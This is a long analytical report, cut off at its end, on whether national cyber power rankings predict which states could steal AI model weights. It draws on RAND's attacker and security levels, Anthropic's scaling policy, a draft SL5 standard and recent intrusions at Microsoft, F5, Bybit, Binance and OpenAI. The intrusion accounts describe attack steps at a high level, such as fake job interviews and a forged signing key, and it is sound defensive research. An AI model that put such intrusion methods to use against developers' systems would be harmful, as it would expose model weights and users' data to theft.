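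Reputation also shaped which states the researchers looked at. Belfer's first edition started from the five supposed cyber superpowers, although the Belfer Center complains that influential organisations such as the World Economic Forum apply that label without explaining the criteria. The IISS chose its 15 states in four groups: four members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, three of their allies, four states that the alliance regards as threats, and four "at earlier stages" of developing cyber power. It placed all four Five Eyes members in tier one or two, and all four early-stage states in tier three. The tiers for these eight states largely matched what the researchers had assumed when they chose them, though the groupings may simply have been accurate.

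The top places are still probably right, because investigators have documented difficult intrusions by Chinese and Russian groups, and the Snowden documents showed outsiders how American and British operations worked. The agreement between Belfer and the IISS adds only a little to that evidence.

### How firm the middle ranks are

Index designers have standard ways to test whether a rank would hold under reasonable changes of method. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) includes these tests, called uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, as a regular step. Typically the designer recalculates the index many times with different weights, scales or ways of handling missing values, and reports the range of ranks each state gets. Belfer tried equal weights for capability in 2020. In 2022 it checked how its indicators correlated with one another, but it gave no range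 for any state's rank.

Equal weights do not give indicators equal influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who averages three scores for each lecturer:

index = (publications + teaching + administration) / 3

Suppose an index ranks lecturers by their scores for publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. The scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the index is then 7/9, or 0.78, for publications and 1/9, or 0.11, for each of the others. Publications account for most of the variation in the index because lecturers differ much more in their publications than in their teaching or administration.

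Now suppose the dean rescales the scores so that each has a variance of 1, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. Their squared correlations with the index rise to 0.66 each, compared with 0.23 for publications. The two related scores partly measure the same thing, so the index counts it twice. Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the components' actual influence.

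Belfer's index is exposed to both problems. It scales every indicator to run from 0 to 100, but the variances still differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading state has 150 attributed attacks and the lowest has none. A middling state whose count doubles from 3 to 6 gains two points on that indicator. A state whose cyber command turns five moves from 3 to 4 on Belfer's four-point scale and gains 25 points. For a middling state, having its cyber command turn five can therefore add about 12 times as many points as doubling its known attacks.

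The two attack counts also overlap, because CFR used the CSIS list as one of its sources. Belfer counts many indicators under several objectives, so 29 indicators fill 64 places in the calculation. The team says it did this deliberately because one capability can serve several aims, but acknowledges that it boosts any state that scores highly on a repeated indicator.

Recent indices on other subjects suggest how far ranks can move. *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026), which ranks 185 economies, ran 1,000 simulations and found that the 95 per cent range for an economy's rank was 12 places wide on average and 37 at most. The uncertainty was greatest in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close together, and 83 per cent of it came from the choice of weights. *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)* (2026) covers 24 countries, which makes it closer in size to Belfer's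 index. Changing the scaling method moved no country by more than four places, but removing one of the index's three components moved Nigeria by ten and Spain by nine.

These figures don't transfer directly to cyber power, but there are reasons to expect Belfer's middle ranks to be at least as fragile. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) used ten fictitious countries and found that a change of method mostly affected those with unbalanced profiles. North Korea's and Israel's profiles are among the least balanced. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) found its ranks most sensitive to geometric averaging, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. Belfer multiplies capability by intent, which, within a single objective, puts states in the same order as a geometric mean of the two would.

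In Belfer's own charts, multiplying by intent raises Australia 13 places and the United Kingdom 12 in the ranking for destruction. Because this choice can move a country that far, the five places between North Korea and Israel in the overall ranking are too few to show which is the stronger cyber power, let alone which has the better hackers.

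## RAND's levels of attacker capacity

Grading individual operations rather than whole countries lets an AI developer first decide which operations it needs to stop, and then ask which states could carry them out.

### Attackers who use, find or create flaws

An American scheme went part of the way. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), from a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, sorts attackers into six tiers by what they can do with vulnerabilities:

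| Tiers | Vulnerabilities | Lower tier of the pair | Higher tier of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Use known ones | Runs malicious code that others wrote | Writes its own tools for publicly known flaws |
| III and IV | Find new ones | Steals personal and corporate data to sell | Works in larger, well-funded teams, criminal or state |
| V and VI | Create them | Tampers with products during design, manufacture or delivery | Combines hacking with spies and physical access, and can run many such operations at once |

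The board's example of a created flaw is a Soviet operation against American diplomats. Soviet engineers replaced a bar inside IBM electric typewriters with one that looked the same but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen of these typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off.

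The Defense Science Board wrote that "just a few countries" had Tier V and VI capabilities, and gave the United States, China and Russia as examples. The only source it cited for Russia was a history of the typewriter operation, so that evidence was almost 30 years old. The board also prepared classified versions of its report, which may contain better evidence.

Attackers in the top tiers use the simplest methods that will work, as the Belfer team also observed. According to the board, they do this because common techniques make them hard to distinguish from other attackers and keep their best tools secret. States can also give advanced tools to the criminals and companies they use as proxies.

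The board concluded that the Pentagon could not fully defend its systems against Tier V and VI attackers and would have to deter them as well. A company doesn't have that option, since it can't threaten a foreign government with retaliation.

The tiers still describe the most each attacker can do. If a Tier VI state assigns six people to a routine break-in, that is not a Tier VI operation.

### Five levels of operation

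Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND, graded operations instead. They defined five operational capacity levels:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
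| OC4 | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures are rough upper limits, and each level includes everything below it. RAND gives each level a title, such as "amateur attempts" for OC1, but treats the titles only as examples, so a criminal gang with the resources in the OC4 row would count as OC4.

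An operation at the top level, OC5, uses up to 3,000 years of labour if it lasts three years, compared with 100 for an operation at OC4, the level below. The budgets understate a state's resources, because it has already paid for many of its tools and can reuse them. Nevo and colleagues point out that another operation therefore costs a state much less than it would cost someone starting from scratch.

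RAND does not name any state in its definitions of OC4 and OC5. It describes OC4 as including "many of the world’s leading state-sponsored groups" and many foreign intelligence agencies, and estimates that the top cyber nations can run such operations more than 100 times a year. It reserves OC5 for the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most.

Nevo and colleagues name three states when they discuss how much governments invest. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spent between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations. These figures describe national effort, and RAND doesn't use them to place any of the three at a level, so a developer has to judge for itself which states can reach OC5.

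### The matching levels of security

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can stop the category of operations with the same number. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber institutions. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that someone could plausibly claim would thwart most top-priority operations.

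The team set the requirements for each level by assessing which attacks each group of attackers could carry out. It generally placed a defence against an attack at the lowest level where the corresponding group of attackers had more than a 20 per cent chance of success. It then adjusted the results with experts and added two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

One SL4 measure is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so such a limit can make copying them impractically slow. In a hypothetical case where the weights fill 2 terabytes, copying them would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second and more than six years at 10 kilobytes a second. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others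 thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

RAND (2024) stated that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". SL5 requires the developer to keep a model's weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is in production use. RAND thought some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop and would probably need help from the national security community.

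### How experts rated the attacks

Nevo and colleagues listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories and asked experts how likely each was to succeed at each level. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points. The table below gives the average score in each category for the top three levels. The averages are rough because each score covers a range.

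| Category | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Compromising credentials | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Undermining access controls | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Physical access | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
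| Supply chain | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

By these ratings, a standard state operation (OC4) is nearly as good as a top-priority one (OC5) at running code on a victim's machines and compromising credentials. The top-priority one is much better at recruiting or planting people, reaching isolated networks and getting into buildings. National rankings of cyber power mostly concern computers and networks, so they miss much of what separates OC5 from OC4.

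The scores don't give the chance of stealing weights from a hardened AI developer. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security. If an attack was aimed at a particular defence, they assumed the victim had that defence too. They also counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief still needed several other attacks to copy them.

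### A state's ceiling and its priorities

A state that can reach OC5 also runs many operations at lower levels, and most of its victims face attacks well below OC5. The threat to an AI developer therefore depends on whether the state would use its best capabilities against that company.

Suppose a very capable state assigns a routine OC4 team to attack an AI developer, while a weaker state that can't go beyond OC4 assigns its best people. At first, both pose about the same threat, though the stronger state can escalate if its team fails. A developer that looked only at national rankings would worry about the stronger state and might ignore the weaker one.

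Belfer's intent scores cover broad aims, such as building up a technology industry, so they don't show which targets a state would put first. The developer needs to know whether a state would assign one of its few elite teams to stealing the developer's weights instead of targeting military plans or foreign ministries. The state's priorities can change quickly if the developer's next model is much more valuable than the last.

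A state can also make several cheaper attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. Ten OC4 operations would cost at most $100 million, a tenth of the OC5 limit. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a defence that stops one may stop them all and the developer may learn from any attempt it detects. Still, a developer at SL4 can't assume that only an OC5 operation would succeed, because SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations, not all of them.

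### What Anthropic says it will stop

A developer's stated target can differ greatly from what it promises to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Its security standard at the time, ASL-3, did not cover state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that could build new attacks using zero-days. The standard stopped roughly where RAND's OC4 level begins.

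Anthropic changed its approach in 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The version that took effect in July was still current in December, according to Anthropic's website.

The company plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that the industry protect such models with security roughly in line with SL4.

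It also recommends roughly SL4 for models that can automate AI research. At that point, it recommends that developers show that stealing the weights would not make even teams backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 seems too low for that, because RAND defines it as protection against standard operations, and a top-tier state could mount an OC5 operation against a model that valuable. The policy does allow for stronger or weaker security, depending on which attackers a credible international safety regime does not bind.

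For this stage, Anthropic plans to run research projects on "unprecedented levels of security against the world’s best-resourced attackers" and to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development. It does not promise that the projects will succeed.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company made the change because some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the announcement, adds that the company cited RAND's phrase "currently not possible". But RAND was describing SL5, so the phrase is weaker support for not committing to SL4.

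In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the industry safe, anything less from Anthropic must be insufficient. Anthropic could reply that its restraint would achieve little if competitors left similar models poorly guarded. That is a reasonable argument about total risk, but Anthropic's weights would be no safer from a state that wants them.

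### Work towards SL5

The most concrete work on stopping OC5 operations comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), takes its description of the attacker almost directly from RAND, as the equivalent of 1,000 people spending years and up to $1 billion. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

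The draft is mainly for companies that are close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that much of such a company's value would come from using its models internally, which makes it more practical to keep them off the internet. This would also give foreign states a strong reason to steal the models.

Under the draft standard, the company would keep its most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Only approved code could run there. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose it. The buildings would meet parts of the US standard for rooms that hold top-level intelligence.

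Some of this depends on hardware that doesn't yet exist. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and that commercial designs don't aim to resist physical attack. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, which is one reason the group published its early requirements before finishing the full standard.

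Staff are the hardest part to secure. The draft describes its five-level vetting system for employees as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leaves open whether it would be enough. RAND's experts gave OC5 operations the highest score for every kind of human intelligence attack, so weak vetting could undo much of the technical work. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, argues that only governments have the powers SL5 requires, and that companies will underinvest because most of the benefit goes to society.

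Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, Google DeepMind's former head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security, and Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA. They add that these people do not necessarily endorse the draft. Their involvement suggests that the companies' security staff take OC5 attackers seriously, but it isn't a claim by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic that they can stop one.

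### How much rests on expert judgement

RAND's ratings are opinions, and the experts disagreed most about the levels most relevant to this report. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 from leading AI companies and six government information security specialists. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks. The experts' views on what would stop the strongest attackers ranged from the belief that SL3 would be enough for everyone to the belief that no system would ever be a serious obstacle to OC5.

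The published scores don't show this disagreement. If half the experts gave an attack 1 and half gave it 5, the average would be 3, the same as if they had all given it 3. RAND describes in the text which topics the experts disagreed on, but its table gives no range for any score.

RAND argues that records of known attacks would be a worse guide than expert judgment, because many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The team also looked for real cases of each kind of attack and rejected any expert's claim that contradicted the evidence. RAND offers the security levels as a starting point for a company's own plans, not as a standard.

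This is a good reason to ask experts, especially those who have seen secret operations. It doesn't help outsiders check the answers, and the ratings for OC5 are the hardest to check because so few cases are public. The levels are more reliable as definitions, because a company can ask whether its defences would hold against 100 people working for a year even if it distrusts the ratings.

RAND has since repeated the exercise for the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on 20 experts, who also considered human intelligence the most serious threat. The scores mean something slightly different from the earlier ones, because each expert gave a yes-or-no answer on whether an attack was feasible and the team converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore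 show that many experts thought an attack possible, not that it would usually work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged. The definitions include the number of people involved, but AI agents now do some of the work of finding flaws and writing exploits, so the lower levels may already need revising. Ten criminals with good agents could be closer to OC4 than their number suggests, though agents would not give them a state's legal cover or its access to telephone networks.

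## How well the rankings fit known intrusions into technology companies

Five intrusions between 2023 and 2026 left enough of a public record to compare with the rankings. The victims were Microsoft (twice), the networking company F5, and the cryptocurrency exchanges Bybit and Binance. Older cases would be a less fair test because the Belfer index counts attributed attacks, so its rankings would partly reflect those same cases. The IISS published its tiers in 2021, and Belfer published the second edition of its index in September 2022, before any of the five intrusions became public.

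### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Microsoft's email service (Friedman, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board releases report on Microsoft Exchange intrusion*). The victims included senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents for the US government, assessed that the group had ties to the Chinese state. The hackers had access for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department's staff spotted the intrusion and alerted Microsoft.

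The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge proof that they had logged in as someone else. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for company and government accounts too.

It is hard to say how much skill this took because, according to the board, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. Stealing a secret that so few people should have been able to reach suggests unusual ability. But the board also found that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*) and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. For example, the key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier.

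Investigators can find a mistake at almost any large company after a break-in, so a list of errors is weak evidence that the errors mattered. The board provided much better evidence by also comparing Microsoft with other large cloud providers, which had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

The case is an imperfect guide to weight theft because a signing key is tiny compared with model weights, so limiting how fast data can leave a network would not stop anyone from copying the key.

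### Russian intelligence in Microsoft's email

A second state got into Microsoft within months. In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard tried common passwords on Microsoft accounts until one worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) explains that it was an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. The group used the account's permissions to read the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders. Microsoft noticed the break-in about seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024.

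Dark Reading's *Microsoft Shares New Guidance in Wake of 'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattack* links Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also blamed Russian state hackers, and reported in its emergency directive *ED 24-02* (2024) that they had taken correspondence between federal agencies and Microsoft.

The hackers continued their attack after Microsoft discovered them. In March 2024 the company said they were using information from the stolen emails to try to gain further access, and had reached some of its source code and internal systems. It said it had found no evidence that they had compromised the systems it runs for customers. *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the statement.

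The group that broke into Microsoft in 2023 got in by guessing a password. It then used more skill to keep its access and hide its activity, creating its own applications inside Microsoft's system. The same group had slipped malicious code into updates from the software company SolarWinds in 2020, in one of the most accomplished espionage operations on record, so it evidently guessed a password in 2023 because that was enough. The Belfer Center's National Cyber Power Index had warned that capable attackers may use simple methods, which is why it did not judge attackers by the complexity of their methods.

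### F5's source code

The theft from F5 is probably the closest of the five to the theft of model weights. F5 makes equipment and software that many large organisations use to manage and protect their internet traffic. In October 2025 it disclosed an intrusion it had discovered in August, in which hackers gained long-term access to the systems where it develops its main product line. They copied some of the source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet made public. The theft did not stop anything from working, and the same would be true if someone copied a model's weights.

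F5 blamed a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" but did not name the country. Bloomberg reported that people briefed on the investigation suspected China, and that the hackers had been inside F5's network for at least a year. It also reported that they got in through F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. If that is right, the hackers got in easily, and the hard part was staying hidden for so long in a security company's network.

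The attribution to China is weaker here than in the Microsoft case, because it rests on unnamed sources.

### Bybit and Binance

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group. Investigators traced the theft to a laptop belonging to a developer at Safe, a company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. The hackers had compromised the laptop 17 days before the theft. They then altered Safe's web page so that Bybit's staff saw a routine transfer and approved a different one.

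The same group stole four times as much from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. The FBI and the US Secret Service both attributed the theft to the group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied involvement.

*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises Binance's unusually full account of the intrusion. In June, an engineer installed malicious software while trying to get a popular AI coding tool. Binance caught it and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer and other developers. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. At the second interview they set a coding assignment, which gave them control of the engineer's computer when the engineer downloaded it. Binance's security software did not detect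 the malware.

By 20 October the hackers were moving from that computer to two others. Nine days later they reached the tools that control Binance's cryptocurrency wallets and sent out $6.34 billion. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion of it. An AI developer can't freeze stolen model weights in a similar way, because the thief can make more copies.

Outsiders saw much less of this campaign than Binance did. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, estimated the attack took around 36 hours to prepare. TRM was describing the transactions it could see, while Binance traced the campaign back more than four months. Published estimates of how long other operations took may be too short for the same reason.

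In both thefts, the hackers first deceived one developer or infected that person's device, which does not take rare technical skill. The later steps were harder because the hackers had to understand how each company approved transfers, replace legitimate tools without anyone noticing and, at Binance, erase their tracks. Binance called the campaign "sophisticated". Victims usually say this, but here the sequence of events supports it. Security experts suspect that the hackers used AI to research targets and deceive staff (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*), but nobody has confirmed this.

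### Intrusions into AI developers

As of 5 December 2026, there seems to have been no public report of a state stealing the weights of a leading AI model, though there were several reports of less serious or different operations.

North Korea came closest to an AI company's own systems. *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* (Palmer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft attributed an attack on Mastra to a North Korean group. Mastra makes a free framework for building AI applications, so an attacker who tampers with it can reach the people who install it. Mastra does not train frontier models, and the attack does not show how the same group would fare against a company that does.

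In July 2026 a group with links to China posed as well-known experts, including a former White House official, and invited AI specialists at universities, think tanks and law firms to join a fictitious policy committee. Greig (2026) reports in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* that anyone who replied received a link to a fake login page. This technique is common, and a group could use it to collect contacts and correspondence before trying a harder attack.

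Chinese companies have also copied some of the abilities of American models without breaking into the developers' systems. They sent the models millions of requests and trained their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI described this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and thought that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed it. Neither Belfer nor the IISS measures anything that would predict a campaign of this kind.

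Security researchers, not a state, carried out the most revealing break-in at a leading developer. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that they worked at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, and were taking part in OpenAI's programme for rewarding people who find flaws. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), the researchers found a flaw in the software that hosts OpenAI's discussion forum on 23 July 2026. They asked Anthropic's model Claude to write code to exploit it. The first attempts failed, but Anthropic released a new version that evening, and by the next day the code worked.

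The forum's server held login tokens that also worked on ChatGPT, including some that belonged to OpenAI employees. Through one employee's account, the researchers could read files in a private code repository that reportedly contains OpenAI's algorithmic secrets. They stopped there and reported the problem, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI described the access as "limited". People familiar with its systems told the newspaper that the repository should not contain model weights.

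This was a small operation by RAND's measures of people and time, far below what a state can mount. India ranks 26th of 30 in the Belfer index, and no national ranking could have predicted an operation that a few people at one Indian company carried out in two days.

### What rank predicted

The table sets the five intrusions beside the rankings. Belfer's capability rank is for the objective closest to what the hackers were after.

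| Victim | State blamed | Way in | Belfer overall | Belfer capability for that aim | IISS tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (key) | China | Unknown theft of an old key, then a faulty check | 2 | 2 (foreign intelligence) | 2 |
| Microsoft (email) | Russia | Guessed password | 3 | 8 (foreign intelligence) | 2 |
| F5 | China, in press reports | Exposed software, in press reports | 2 | 2 (commerce and technology) | 2 |
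| Bybit | North Korea | A supplier's developer | 14 | 1 (wealth) | 3 |
| Binance | North Korea | Fake job interview | 14 | 1 (wealth) | 3 |

China has the highest overall rank of the three states, and the theft of the Microsoft key looks like the hardest single step in any of these operations, which supports the rankings. The order below China is less clear. North Korea ranks 11 places below Russia, although the Binance theft seems to have needed more stages and more preparation than the entry into Microsoft's email. But the Russian group wanted to read email and could do so with fairly simple methods, so the comparison reflects how well each victim guarded what the hackers wanted. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because a random ranking of three states would have a one in six chance of getting the order right.

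Belfer's overall ranking is a poor guide to North Korea, but its separate ranking for amassing wealth is a good one. Belfer ranked North Korea first for that capability in 2022, and the two largest thefts in the table followed. These were fairly easy to predict, since anyone who had read a list of past cryptocurrency thefts would have expected North Korea to commit more.

The IISS ranking fits this case less well. In 2021 the IISS thought North Korea incapable of sustained or sophisticated operations, but the Binance campaign was clearly sustained and fairly sophisticated. The IISS may have been right at the time. According to Chainalysis, another company that tracks cryptocurrency, the average loss per North Korean attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, as Greig reports. Richer targets and the enormous theft from Binance explain part of the increase, so it doesn't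 measure skill directly. But a company that relied on the 2021 assessment in 2026 would have badly underestimated North Korea, whether the assessment was wrong from the start or had become outdated.

Stealing money requires some of the same skills as espionage, for which Belfer ranks North Korea's capability 29th. Before they could take any money, the hackers had to study Binance's staff, stay hidden in its network and work out how its most sensitive systems operated. A thief of model weights would need to do all of this too. The thefts do not show whether North Korea could copy several terabytes out of a network built to prevent it.

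Russia's eighth place for foreign intelligence capability also looks too low. The email case adds only a little evidence for this, because a less capable service could have guessed the same password. The group's actions after guessing it and its earlier record are better evidence.

### The attacker's rank or the defender's lapse

Ordinary weaknesses played a part in all five cases, if the press reports about F5 are correct. Two states with different methods got into Microsoft within a year, so something about Microsoft's security may explain both intrusions. Hacktron's entry into OpenAI also suggests that the victim's security matters, because the attackers had no state backing.

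The attacker's ability could still matter a lot, because these intrusions all succeeded, and a list of successes can't show how often each kind of attacker fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled state attacks 20 well-defended companies and gets into ten, while a less skilled one attacks 200 and also gets into ten. Investigators would find a lapse behind every intrusion, but the skilled state succeeds half the time and the other only one time in 20.

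Binance says it stopped 57 separate North Korean attempts during 2026, one of the few public figures for failed attempts. If only one other attempt succeeded, Binance blocked about 98 per cent of the attempts it knows about and still lost $6.3 billion. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 58 chance of success, an attacker would need about 40 attempts for an even chance of getting in. But the hackers used what they learned in June to plan later attempts, so the attempts were not independent and the later ones were probably more dangerous.

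This suggests that a state's willingness to keep attacking one company for months can substitute for a good deal of skill, and may matter more than its place in a ranking. Belfer's intent scores are the closest measure of that willingness, but they would not have identified Binance as a target.

There are also only five cases, involving three states. The United States, which both rankings put first, does not appear, and neither do Israel or the United Kingdom. Their operations are less likely to become public, a problem that affects all records of this kind. The selection may also leave out China's most skilled operations. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected links to China had used an AI tool to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies,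 NYT reports* (2026). Those networks should be much better defended than a test account at Microsoft. If officials confirm the report and explain how the hackers got in, the breach would be a better test of China's ability than either of the China cases in the table.

The victims' security also limits the test. There is no sign that any of the four companies had built its systems to RAND's SL4 or SL5, and the leading AI developers have not done so yet. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies were at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems when making the assessments. But Anthropic's own risk report in August had described state attackers with new zero-day exploits as "out of scope" for its safeguards.

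The five cases are therefore a reasonable guide to the threat AI developers face now, but a worse guide to what they would face after reaching SL4. A guessed password or a fake job interview should not be enough to reach the model weights of a company at that level. An attacker would need something more like the theft of Microsoft's key, the only step in these cases that investigators could not explain.

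## Which states could attack a hardened AI developer

A state must meet four conditions to steal model weights from a hardened AI developer and benefit from them. It needs top-level technical skill, access through the developer's staff or suppliers (or legal power over them), and enough computing power to run the stolen model. Its leaders must also be willing to commit some of their best people and exploits to one company and accept the consequences if the theft is discovered.

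In the Belfer index, strength on one objective makes up for weakness on another. This is a poor way to assess threats to an AI developer, because excellent hackers are no threat to a company their government doesn't want to steal from. Skill and access can partly replace each other, though, since an employee who can already open the files has much less hacking to do. Computing power is less essential, because a state without it could still steal the model weights and sell them, publish them or give them to a partner.

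### How far the rankings cover the conditions

Both Belfer and the IISS try to assess technical skill, but neither separates a state's best team from its ordinary ones.

No ranking measures a state's access to a developer. The IISS category for core cyber intelligence comes closest, because it covers intelligence agencies and their partnerships. A state's legal power over a developer depends on where the developer has its offices, data centres and suppliers. A government can send police into a data centre on its own territory even if its hackers are unskilled. Two developers may therefore face different threats from the same state, which a national ranking can't reflect.

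Belfer's intent scores come closest to measuring a state's willingness to attack, but they don't show which targets it would prioritize or how much retaliation it would risk.

The rankings cover computing power only indirectly, through patents, technology companies and digital industry. How much computing power a thief needs to run a stolen model depends on the purpose. If the model's weights fill 2 terabytes and each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, ten chips can hold one copy, and a working system needs somewhat more. Most governments could get that many for a spy agency's own use. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies to speed up AI research, takes whole data centres.

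### Whom governments name as threats

Official threat assessments are better evidence of willingness than Belfer's intent scores, because intelligence agencies can use secret sources instead of relying on what a government admits. In its latest *Annual Threat Assessment*, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups as critical threats to American networks. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that China and Russia were the most persistent and active of these threats (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

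British officials name much the same states. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports on a lecture in which Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), singled out Russia, China and Iran. The centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting systems in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75 per cent were linked to states.

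But these are lists of adversaries, not of the most capable states, so a state's absence from them is not evidence that it lacks skill. The American assessment covers the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the following year, so it leaves out the United States itself. Its cyber chapter mentions Israel only in connection with Iran, which struggled to defend itself against Israeli attacks in 2025.

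The agreement between American and British officials is also weaker confirmation than it seems, since the two governments share intelligence and have the same adversaries. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the American assessment understates cyber risks. More important for an AI developer, the assessment's chapter on AI describes China's ambition to lead the field but does not mention the theft of models.

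### Applying the conditions

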